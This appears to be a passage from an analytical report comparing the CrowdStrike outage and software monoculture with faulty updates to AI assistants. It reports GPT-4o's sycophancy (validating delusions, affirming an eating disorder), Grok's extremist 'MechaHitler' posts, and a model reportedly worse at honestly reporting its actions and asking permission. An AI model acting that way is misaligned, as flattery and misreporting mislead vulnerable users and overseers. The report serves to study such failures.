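Microsoft is building a Windows endpoint security platform for this purpose. Windows would collect the information that security products need and pass it to them outside the kernel. In June 2025 Microsoft said that a group of vendors would get a private preview the following month so that they could start rebuilding their products. It is unclear how many had moved their main protections onto the platform by late 2026. Even with the preview, a vendor's existing code stays in the kernel of a customer's computer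 until the vendor finishes the rebuilt product and the customer installs it.

Linux has an intermediate solution called eBPF, which lets a vendor load small programs into the kernel only after a checker has examined them for dangerous behaviour, such as reading memory they aren't allowed to access. CIRCL considered it promising, though not yet a substitute for kernel drivers on Windows. Falcon for Linux can use either eBPF or its older kernel module.

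Crashes have occurred with both the older kernel module and the safer eBPF method. If Garrett was right, the kernel module caused the Debian crashes in April. Around May 2024, some Rocky Linux users found that their servers froze after an upgrade if Falcon was running. A support article by Red Hat, which sells its own version of Linux, traces the same kind of crash to an eBPF program. In the forum thread *Crowdstrike*, one user stopped the freezing by switching Falcon back to the kernel module.

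CrowdStrike's support staff attributed the May crashes to a bug in the kernel, which was supposed to contain Falcon's programs. An operating system vendor can repair such a bug for every product at once, so eBPF is still useful. But the crashes show that the boundary around those programs is only as reliable as the code that enforces it. The same will be true of Microsoft's platform. If most security products come to rely on it, each will be able to do less damage, but a fault in the platform could affect them all.

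### The dispute over kernel access

Security vendors want kernel access because it lets their products monitor more of the system, start early and resist tampering, as Microsoft and Meyers explained after the outage. A product that crashes harmlessly is still of limited use if an attacker can close it. Critics answer that the operating system should provide these advantages without giving outsiders the power to crash it. One told Fortune (2024) that no third party should be able to destabilise the Windows kernel in 2024.

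After the outage, Microsoft blamed European competition policy, saying that a 2009 commitment to the European Commission about access for competitors obliged it to keep the kernel open to them. The Internet Governance Project (2024) treats the episode as a trade-off between security and mandated interoperability, a legal duty to let other companies' products work with one's own. On this view, regulators protected competition among security vendors and accepted a less stable Windows in return.

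The undertaking requires Microsoft to give other vendors the same programming interfaces that its own security products use, but it does not explicitly require kernel access. Microsoft could not keep kernel access for its own security products while denying it to competitors, but it could have moved all security products out of the kernel, including its own. Pixel Envy's *CrowdStrike Fallout* makes this argument and asks why Microsoft had not done so. This reading seems stronger. The undertaking made it difficult for Microsoft to restrict only its competitors, and Microsoft had its own reasons not to restrict everyone, since it would have had to rebuild its own products and persuade other vendors to rebuild theirs.

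Apple had already restricted kernel access on the Mac, and Pixel Envy notes that CrowdStrike praised the change at the time, calling reduced privileges "always a more secure approach". CrowdStrike later defended kernel access on Windows under oath, which is awkward given that praise. It could reply that Apple had supplied another way to get the information that kernel access provides, while Microsoft had supplied no alternative or an inadequate one. CrowdStrike sent the faulty file only to Windows machines in July 2024, so the outage didn't test whether Apple's restrictions would have protected Macs.

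The vendors' remaining worry is dependence on a competitor. If Microsoft decides which events a product outside the kernel can see, and how soon, it also influences how good that product can be. The best protection would be for Microsoft's own security software to have the same access as its competitors' products, so the 2009 undertaking is more useful to the new platform than Microsoft's complaint about it implies.

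### How long protection can wait

CrowdStrike (2024) said the purpose of its content updates was to adapt quickly to new threats, and Cloudflare gave the same reason for rebuilding its bot file so often. Dekker points out that both outages began in systems meant to protect computers. This is probably not a coincidence, since few other products combine such wide powers with such frequent changes.

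Releasing a rule in stages delays protection for some customers. If a vendor takes four hours to move a new rule through all its stages, customers in the last group are exposed for four hours to an attack the vendor already knows how to stop. For most rules, few of those customers will meet the attack in that time, but four hours could be too long against a worm that spreads by itself.

The three outages suggest that the necessary delay is often much shorter. Google was investigating within two minutes of the first crashes, and Cloudflare's automated test detected its fault in three. CrowdStrike's file usually crashed a computer at the next named-pipe event. A first stage of perhaps 15 to 30 minutes would have exposed all three faults while reducing protection only slightly. Cloudflare had regarded instant worldwide changes as an advantage of its own system, but concluded after the outages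 that they were "rarely necessary".

Software can also respond to a fault by letting work continue without the check. Google plans to let requests through if part of Service Control fails, which is sensible for quotas but would be reckless for passwords. A security sensor that shuts itself down after a fault also carries a risk, because the computer keeps running without its protection. During the Cloudflare outage, some companies may have rerouted their traffic to keep their websites open, which could also have bypassed Cloudflare's filters. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for these companies to ask afterwards, including who had approved the changes and whether temporary workarounds had become permanent.

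Vendors need a way to skip staged rollout for the rare attack that requires an immediate response. Cloudflare revised its procedures for such emergencies as part of Code Orange. CrowdStrike now lets customers refuse or delay an update even in an emergency, so the people who bear the result make the decision, though many of them know less about the threat than CrowdStrike does. Engineers using an emergency procedure will also be rushed and have the least time for testing. Both of Cloudflare's outages followed changes intended to improve security or bot detection.

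## Theory: shared software, tight connections and the size of a failure

Long before July 2024, researchers had explained how small faults become large failures. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied how quickly trouble passes from one part of a system to the next. The security expert Dan Geer and six colleagues warned that it is dangerous for nearly everyone to run the same software. More recently, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that organisations sharing one algorithm can make worse decisions even when nothing breaks.

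### Tight coupling

Perrow set out his theory in *Normal Accidents*, a 1984 book on high-risk technologies. One of his main cases was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Uptime Institute's *Solving the Issue of Complex Systems Failure* (2023) lists the causes he identified: a plumbing problem, a stuck valve and an ambiguous indicator light. Each was minor, but together they put the plant out of control in 13 seconds and damaged the reactor core in less than ten minutes.

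Perrow classified systems by two properties. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly that operators cannot pause it to find out what is wrong. Loosely coupled systems, he wrote in a passage quoted by HuffPost, can absorb shocks without becoming unstable. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so when a lecturer falls ill, the class can meet next week instead. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow concluded that serious accidents there were unavoidable in the long run. He called them "normal" for that reason, not because they are common.

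Perrow's theory fits how the July 2024 outage spread better than how it began. Delta's crew schedules were tightly coupled, so one cancellation led to others, while ECU Health's wards were coupled more loosely. But Perrow was describing accidents that happen even though everyone is trying hard to be safe, and CrowdStrike had not tested its new rule on any computer.

Perrow (2011), in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, applied the theory to software. He favoured modular design, which divides a program into parts that depend on each other as little as possible. Errors then tend to stay inside one module, and an intruder who gets into an application cannot easily reach the kernel. Integrated design is often cheaper and faster to build, but errors spread through it more easily. Perrow was criticising Microsoft, though he admitted he could not prove its software was the problem.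 His argument applies at least as well to Falcon, because CrowdStrike had put the code that read its daily updates inside the kernel.

The main objection to Perrow came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. They studied organisations, such as air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers, that run dangerous, complex systems with very few disasters. Their work suggests that good management can prevent accidents he thought unavoidable. Perrow's theory is also hard to test because it doesn't predict when an accident will happen. In 2011 he guessed that a software failure killing 1,000 people might be five or ten years away, and ten years passed without a well-documented case.

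### Everyone running the same software

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) compared the world's computers to a field planted with a single crop. More than 90% of personal computers ran Windows, so an attack that worked on one would work on nearly all. They worried most about worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next. They thought a country could guard a few unique systems, such as air traffic control, but not millions of identical home and office computers.

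Geer and colleagues also distinguished redundancy from diversity. A spare computer protects against random breakdowns, but not against a flaw it shares with the original, as Delta found with its Windows backups. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in any critical industry or in government. The trade association that published their work had campaigned against Microsoft, but it said they had reached their conclusions independently.

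The July 2024 outage fits this theory only partly. Every copy of CrowdStrike's file came from the company itself rather than spreading from machine to machine. CrowdStrike also had less than a fifth of its market, so a 50% limit on security vendors would not have affected it. But a company that buys Falcon usually wants it on most of its computers, so many customers were close to a monoculture internally, even though the market was not.

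Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, later had second thoughts. In his 2010 essay *Software Monoculture*, he pointed out that the Storm worm had infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls, antivirus programs and settings, and these differences stop many attacks. Perrow gave much the same explanation for why the Windows monoculture had done less harm than people feared. In July 2024 such differences gave much less protection, because Falcon was one of the defences and customers' computers trusted its updates.

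Schneier's other objections were that diversity is expensive and that two systems are little better than one. Dave Aucsmith had already objected to the cost in *Monoculture*, a 2003 exchange with Geer. He noted that airlines standardise their aircraft so that pilots and mechanics need to know fewer types, rather than buying as many types as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them.

### Illustration: 1,000 hospitals

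Suppose 1,000 hospitals each lose their computers on 1% of days (these numbers are invented). If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals lose their computers on an average day. The standard deviation is the square root of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 3, so on most days between 7 and 13 hospitals are affected. More than 20 are affected on only about one day in 650.

Now suppose every failure has the same cause, such as a bad update from a shared supplier. Each hospital still fails on 1% of days, and the average is still ten failures a day. But on 99 days out of 100 no hospital fails, and on the remaining day all 1,000 fail together.

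If each failure did the same harm regardless of what happened elsewhere, both cases would be equally bad in the long run. Correlated failure is worse because hospitals can cover for each other. Ambulances can go to another hospital when ten are down, but not when all 1,000 are. One advantage of shared failures is that engineers have only one cause to find.

Suppose two suppliers each serve 500 hospitals and fail independently. All 1,000 hospitals now fail together only once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years, instead of every 100 days. If a region can manage with half its hospitals, the second supplier is worth a great deal, even though half the hospitals fail together about once every 50 days and the standard deviation falls only from about 100 to 70. Schneier's doubt about a second system mainly concerned intruders, who may need to break into only one of the two to get what they want.

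### What a shared vendor protects against

The case for standard software comes mostly from security. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports on an expert workshop about a US Air Force plan to give its desktop computers nearly identical software. The participants concluded that a standard setup protects well against attacks that exploit badly configured computers. Experts can prepare one configuration very carefully, whereas in a varied network somebody will almost certainly have set up a machine wrongly. But a standard setup also makes any flaw in the software itself more dangerous. The participants still recommended going ahead because they believed configuration mistakes were the more common weakness, although they had no data to confirm it.

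The workshop recommended automatic variation to protect against software flaws, for example in where each computer keeps a program's data in memory. An attack written for one layout then usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. A crash is better than a takeover if the danger is a spy, but the variation doesn't help when the crash itself is the harm. Windows has varied its memory layout since Vista, but millions of machines still crashed in July 2024.

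After the outage Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that concentration can create fragile systems. Foundation for American Innovation's *Did Concentration Exacerbate the CrowdStrike Outage?* (2024) replies that concentration also protects against attacks every day, and that faults could be more frequent with more vendors. (It mistakenly describes the 8.5 million crashed Windows machines as copies of Microsoft Office.)

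To include this benefit in the hospital example, suppose one expert vendor cuts each hospital's failures from 1% of days to 0.1%. The average falls from ten failures a day to one, but all 1,000 hospitals fail together about every 2.7 years. The shared vendor is still the better choice unless a joint failure does more than ten times the harm of 1,000 separate failures. That depends on how well hospitals can cover for each other, and the comparison also depends on whether the vendor really is that much better. Customers may be able to keep the benefit of the vendor's expertise with less risk of joint failure, because much of the danger in July 2024 came from releasing the update to everyone at once, and a vendor can stagger its releases without losing any expertise.

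### Many organisations, one algorithm

The harm that Geer and colleagues described requires something to go wrong. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can be harmful even when it works as intended. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiter or an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking, including the same mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

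If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm used its own recruiter instead, it would get a fresh opinion on the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second. Under that assumption, a fresh opinion is valuable, and both firms lose it when they share a ranking.

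They also assume that a firm hiring second does better if its competitor used a less accurate ranking, because good candidates are more likely to be left. A firm that switches to the algorithm therefore makes it harder for the other to hire well. They prove that, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose regardless of what the other did, even though both would hire better people on average if both kept their recruiters. But if the algorithm is accurate enough, sharing it is better for everyone.

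The result depends on how the rankings go wrong. Under one standard model of errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference. Under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor. The losses in the numerical examples are small. In one with three candidates, total quality is about 4% lower than with recruiters. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551.

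Kleinberg and Raghavan could not put a general limit on the loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit for a hiring market with shared advice. It concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in such markets, but leaves open whether the same holds in other models. Even when the total loss is limited, every employer may still reject the same candidate because of the same mistake.

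This theory explains little about July 2024, when the harm was sudden and obvious. It is more relevant to AI that gives advice, because organisations that consult the same model could all make slightly worse decisions for years without a crash to alert them.

### Illustration: a crash and a bad answer

A second illustration compares a faulty update with faulty advice. In both, the harm equals the number of machines or people the defect reaches before someone stops it, times the chance that it takes effect, times the loss per case. The table multiplies the first two factors to give the number of cases. The figures for the AI model are invented. They assume that it has 500 million users, that one in 1,000 of them gets a seriously wrong answer, and that one in five of those acts on it.

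| Situation | Reached before the halt | Chance of taking effect | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update sent to everyone | 8.5 million machines | About 1 | 8.5 million |
| The same update, halted after a first stage of 1% | 85,000 machines | About 1 | 85,000 |
| Advisory model with a serious error | 500 million people | 1 in 5,000 | 100,000 |
| The same model, halted after a first stage of 1% | 5 million people | 1 in 5,000 | 1,000 |
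| The same model acting without a human check | 500 million people | 1 in 1,000 | 500,000 |

The advisory model reaches about 59 times as many users as the update reached machines, but causes only about 1/85 as many cases. People's judgement reduces the cases only fivefold. Most of the difference comes from the assumption that only one user in 1,000 receives the error. If one in ten received it, 10 million people would act on it, more than the number of machines that crashed. So in this example the error rate matters more than whether the AI advises or acts, and a staged release matters more than human checking.

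The loss per case could reverse the comparison. Hatzor's rough figure of $15 billion in worldwide losses is about $1,800 per crashed machine. For the advisory error to cost as much in total, each of the 100,000 cases would have to cost $150,000. Losses that large are possible if the advice concerns surgery or a pension, but not if it concerns an everyday choice such as what to have for dinner.

How long an error goes unnoticed also matters. People notice a crash at once, but wrong advice can look just like good advice. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes. If one user in 1,000 received the error every day and the developer took ten days to notice, about a million people would act on it, compared with 100,000 in one day. Experiments can replace guesses about how often people follow AI advice and how often different models make the same mistake.

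The formula treats every case as separate, a weakness that Perrow's theory helps to explain. If 100,000 people in different towns take the wrong dose of a hay fever tablet, each mostly harms only themselves. But if a chatbot wrongly tells 100,000 customers of one bank that the bank is about to fail, and they all withdraw their savings that morning, the bank may fail, and customers who never asked the chatbot could lose access to their money. Advice can cause a tightly coupled failure if enough people act on it at once in the same place.

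### From the outage to AI

The worry that a few AI models could become single points of failure is older than the outage. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), first released in May 2024, describes growing dependence on a few AI systems across critical sectors as a systemic risk. In the full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), released in January 2025, 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that a flaw in a general-purpose model can quickly have worldwide effects, because a small number of models reach many millions of users in many sectors. They gave the example of ChatGPT, which had over 100 million users within two months of its launch.

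That example shows how widely ChatGPT is used, but not that anything important would stop if it failed. The experts' point about critical sectors is stronger because it concerns what depends on the model. They also noted that a developer has no practical way to withdraw an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The Google and Cloudflare outages suggest that a faulty model on the developer's own servers would be much easier to replace.

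The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers staged release and human checking of decisions, two safeguards that matter in the second illustration. It says human checking is often impractical, for instance in chat applications with millions of users. It also says people tend to trust AI systems more than they should. If so, the share who act on a serious error could be well above one in five.

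Within days of the outage, the Irish Times column *Global outage should make us question the wisdom of AI* argued that a similar event involving AI could be far more significant and far harder to fix, because the industry wants people to use AI in every part of their lives. The claim about significance is reasonable if the industry succeeds, which the column doubts, but the column gives no reason why the failure would be harder to fix. Its closing example is a person who loses an AI partner because a distant server went down, and a failed server is one of the easier things to repair. AI advice that people have already acted on would be a better example, because withdrawing the model cannot undo what they did.

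The essay on Schneier on Security, by Schneier and Barath Raghavan (not Kleinberg's co-author), does not mention AI, but its economic argument applies well to it. Backup systems and careful releases cost money now, while the supplier pays only a fraction of what a failure costs everyone else. The essay recommends releasing updates to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, but predicts that executives will still prefer to risk a failure. It also praises Netflix for deliberately causing failures in its own systems to teach its engineers to make them robust. AI developers have similar incentives, because an agent with access to a customer's email and accounts is more useful than one without. The 2025 safety report also predicted that competition would discourage spending on safety, but acknowledged that direct studies of AI companies were lacking.

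*On the CrowdStrike Incident*, a blog post from July 2024, predicts that people will give AI systems full control of their computers because refusing would be inconvenient and competitors would do it anyway. It also discusses whether society would be safer with many different AI models. Suppose five models each have an independent 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. The chance that all five fail in the same year is negligible, but the chance that at least one fails is about 5%. Having several models is therefore safer if society can cope with losing one, but more dangerous if a single failure would be catastrophic.

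Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to reach high-stakes work much more slowly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that the limit is how fast people, organisations and institutions can change, not how fast models improve, and that safety concerns also slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, a model could have hundreds of millions of users for years before a hospital let it decide anything by itself, and smaller failures would give warning in the meantime.

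Their argument is most convincing where somebody has to approve an AI system for a dangerous task, such as setting drug doses. It is less convincing for advice, because a doctor can consult a chatbot without the hospital adopting it. Falcon, too, became critical to check-in without any airline choosing it for that purpose. An AI agent that installs updates or manages staff accounts could become critical to a hospital in the same way, even if the hospital would never let it handle prescriptions.

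## Faulty updates to AI assistants: what happened when the advice went wrong

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, far more than the number of Windows machines that CrowdStrike's file crashed. The disruption that followed was nothing like that of July 2024. This fits the claim that a fault reaching many people does little damage unless the software is also deeply integrated, but harm from bad advice is also much harder to count than crashed computers. Anthropic and xAI have also published accounts of faults in their own assistants, Claude and Grok.

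### The thumbs-up signal

ChatGPT ran on the GPT‑4o model, which had received five major updates in its first year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's second and fuller account, describes how such an update works. The model writes answers to a prompt, and OpenAI scores each answer using several reward signals, then adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it.

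The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of recent data, user feedback and ChatGPT's memory of each user. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

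Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but the effects of such changes can add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest answer scores three points higher than a flattering one on the main signal, and that each of three changes shifts the scores by 1.2 points in favour of the flattering answer. The honest answer still scores higher with any one or two of the changes, but with all three, the flattering answer scores 0.6 points higher.

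### Why the update passed its tests

Before its release, the combined model did well on OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, programming and conversation. The safety tests that could block a release were mostly about malicious users, and no pre-release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for some time. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, and the people who tried it seemed to like it.

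The only warning came from expert testers, who chat with each new model. Some of them said the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial with a small group of users was in effect the first stage of a staged release. Such a stage would have stopped CrowdStrike's file, because the crashes would have been obvious. But the fault in OpenAI's update probably improved its trial results. OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training, so the trial was biased in the same direction as the model. CrowdStrike had made a similar mistake by using one definitions file both to write rules and to check them. Releasing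 an update to 1% of users first protects the rest from bad advice only if the developer can recognise the bad advice at that stage.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to announce even small updates, and to let behavioural problems block a release. In April 2025 it had used its tests for deception more to track progress than to block releases, but it has since cancelled at least one release over a model's behaviour. According to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT‑6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model had become worse at telling users honestly what it had done and at asking permission before acting.

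### Five days from release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early use for two days, while people on social media mocked the model's effusive praise. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced the flattery without retraining.

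On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Free users got the old version back first. On Tuesday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was still restoring it for paying subscribers, as MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reported. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* gives the delay before the rollback as three days, which is right counting from the end of the release to the start of the rollback. Some users probably had the faulty version for nearly five days.

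OpenAI is the only source for most of this. In its first account, it said little beyond admitting that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, criticised that account as lacking detail but compared the second to a good report on a computer outage. The second account is also more believable because OpenAI admits there that it overruled its own testers.

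### What is known about harm

OpenAI acknowledged that sycophantic conversations can cause distress, and added in its second account that the updated model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. These statements don't cover what users did after reading the model's answers.

The most alarming published examples came from tests. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a person who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it supplied. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT applauded acute psychotic episodes in another test. A vulnerable person could have received the same answers, but neither example involved an injured user.

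Other reports do describe people in trouble, but they cover ChatGPT over a longer period. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* discusses a Rolling Stone article on people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and argues that the April update made an older pattern much worse. It leaves open how common such cases are. Kashmir Hill's newspaper article about people sent "spiraling" by a chatbot's answers prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on sycophancy at OpenAI.

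An investigator would need two things to blame the April update for a particular case: conversations from those few days and some reason to think the previous version would have answered differently. OpenAI could partly check this by asking both versions the same questions. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison or a count of people harmed.

The update is therefore only moderate evidence for the claim about depth. It reached the assistant's entire, enormous user base within about a day and caused no visible emergency, but flattery is a mild defect in most conversations. Someone who asks how to boil an egg still gets correct instructions along with the compliment. A much harder test of the claim would be a model that gave everyone the wrong dose of a common medicine, or one that gave advice many people had to act on at the same moment.

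### Claude in 2025: the same models, worse answers

Claude's answers got worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the models, not to the models themselves.

From 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8% of requests for a model called Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were set up for much longer documents. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic shared work among its servers made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some people received a series of poor answers.

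Another bug came from a faulty server setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August. People who asked questions in English sometimes got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some of the code Claude wrote had obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the setting on 2 September.

The remaining bug affected how Claude chose its words. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, then picks at random among the likely ones. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find the likeliest candidates, and in certain conditions this method could leave out the best one. In December 2024 Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem, which also hid this fault. The company removed the workaround in late August 2025, believing it had fixed the underlying cause. Like CrowdStrike's missing input, the fault had been harmless for months until a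 reasonable change exposed it.

Anthropic had released its changes to a small group first and run standard tests, but the tests did not detect the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three bugs produced different symptoms in different places. The earliest entry on Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), is dated 9 September, five weeks after the first bug appeared. The page also mentions an incident the company had opened the week before.

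Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips, and two of the bugs occurred only on Google's. This variety limited how far those bugs spread, which supports the argument for diversity that Geer and colleagues made in 2003. But it also gave Anthropic more combinations to test. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Philipp Schmid, who works with developers at Google DeepMind, wondering whether the flexibility was worth the trouble.

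### Grok in July 2025: sixteen hours of public posts

Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted extremist replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a code change, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, that added instructions no longer meant to be in use, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

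xAI found the harmful lines by experimenting with the instructions. Willison (2025) reproduced them. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. That second instruction is harmless under a holiday photo but dangerous under an extremist rant. The fault was a few sentences of ordinary English.

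xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July but did not switch Grok off until about 3 p.m. Pacific time, when the change had been live for 16 hours. It therefore let Grok keep posting for at least three hours while it investigated. Wccftech's *Grok Meltdown* reports that xAI then removed the old instructions and deleted the offensive posts.

Grok on X could publish its answers without anyone checking them first, so it was not purely advisory. This permission is small compared with kernel access, but it let Grok show extremist statements to people who had never asked for them. A private chatbot with the same instructions would have shown such statements only to the person using it.

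xAI said that the fault had nothing to do with the underlying model. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* doubts this explanation, noting that Musk had said he wanted to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts" and that xAI publishes little about its training. The instructions probably did trigger the behaviour, since it began soon after they were added. But if the training had also made the model more willing to follow them, removing a few lines would repair only part of the problem.

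### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic had more quality problems in the spring of 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes complaints that differed depending on when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three unrelated changes.

On 4 March Anthropic reduced the model's default thinking time because long pauses made the program look frozen. Its own tests had shown only slightly worse results. Users could return to the old setting with a single command, and Anthropic made that option easier to find, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

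On 26 March Anthropic introduced a bug that damaged Claude's record of its own reasoning. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was meant to clear the older reasoning once, to save money, but it did so at every later step. Claude had less and less information about why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

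The last change, made on 16 April, was an instruction to keep answers short, including a limit of 25 words between actions. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. When Anthropic ran a wider set of tests after the complaints, one showed a drop of 3%, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic has since promised gradual releases for any change that might make the model less capable. A gradual release may still miss a drop of 3%, because a small group of users takes a long time to produce enough data to detect it.

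### The five incidents compared

| Incident | Visibility | Spread | Effect without a person | Withdrawal | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Obvious, because computers crashed | Customers' online machines over 78 minutes | Stopped the whole computer | File withdrawn after 78 minutes | Crashed machines, about ten days of repairs, missed flights |
| GPT‑4o, April 2025 | Clear from public reaction within days, but hard for one user to judge | All users in about a day | None outside the chat | New instructions after three days, then a rollback of about 24 hours | Advice that people had already read or followed |
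| Claude, August–September 2025 | Stray characters were obvious, but weaker answers were not | From 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to 16% in the worst hour | None in a chat, more in customers' automated programs | First corrections 8 to 30 days after each bug began | Answers and code from the affected period |
| Grok, July 2025 | Obvious and public | One change to the bot on X | Published extremist posts | Bot paused after 16 hours | Any copies of the deleted posts |
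| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Gradual and inconsistent | Different groups of users on three dates | Changes to code, where users allowed them | Reversed after 4 to 34 days | Code written in the meantime |

Less obvious faults tended to last longer. CrowdStrike stopped a worldwide crash in 78 minutes, while Anthropic took a month to correct a fault that at first affected fewer than one request in 100. Five incidents are too few to establish a rule, and the companies had strong reasons to write about these ones. Still, the pattern makes sense, because an automatic monitor can easily detect a stopped computer but can't easily detect an overly flattering answer. A company may not count even complete nonsense as an outage. When Grok gave users bizarre answers in August 2026, xAI said that its services remained operational, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses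 from the chatbot* (2026).

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file quickly, but most of the harm came afterwards, while technicians repaired customers' computers. OpenAI took days to decide to roll back its April 2025 GPT‑4o update, but then restored the old model for everyone from its own servers, so users had nothing to repair. For an assistant like ChatGPT, the number of people who get bad advice depends mainly on how soon the developer notices the problem. Better monitoring could have saved three days in the GPT‑4o case, while a faster rollback would have saved at most one.

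A rollback also can't undo advice already given. If ChatGPT encouraged someone to resign on Saturday, restoring the old model on Tuesday did not give them their job back. The old answers also stay in chat histories, where people can still read and follow them. A developer could warn everyone who had used the faulty version, as a carmaker warns owners about bad brakes, but it usually cannot know who acted on which answer. Finding out would mean reading private conversations, which Anthropic's rules restrict for good reason.

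Computer code falls somewhere in between. If Claude wrote a program with an obvious error, the programmer saw it at once and could ask again. A subtle mistake might stay in a company's software for years after Anthropic corrected the assistant, and nobody would have a reason to trace it to a bug from August 2025. No one knows how much such code exists.

### Faults that pass to the next model

OpenAI could withdraw the April update because it had a good earlier version to restore. A fault that builds up slowly may leave no such version. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example, in which ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the company released GPT‑5.1 in November 2025.

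The cause was a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The signal tended to favour answers that mentioned creatures. Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers used that personality, but they contained two thirds of its mentions of goblins. These mentions then spread to other answers, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's own writing as training material.

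OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal. By then it had already begun training GPT‑5.5, so that model had the habit too, and OpenAI added an instruction to its programming tool to suppress it. Extra mentions of goblins are harmless, but a slight bias in medical or financial advice could pass from one model to the next in the same way and would be much harder to notice.

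### How businesses can fix a model version

People who use ChatGPT directly mostly get the model OpenAI sets as the default. OpenAI changed that model for everyone in May 2026. Hundreds of millions of people use the default model regularly, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026).

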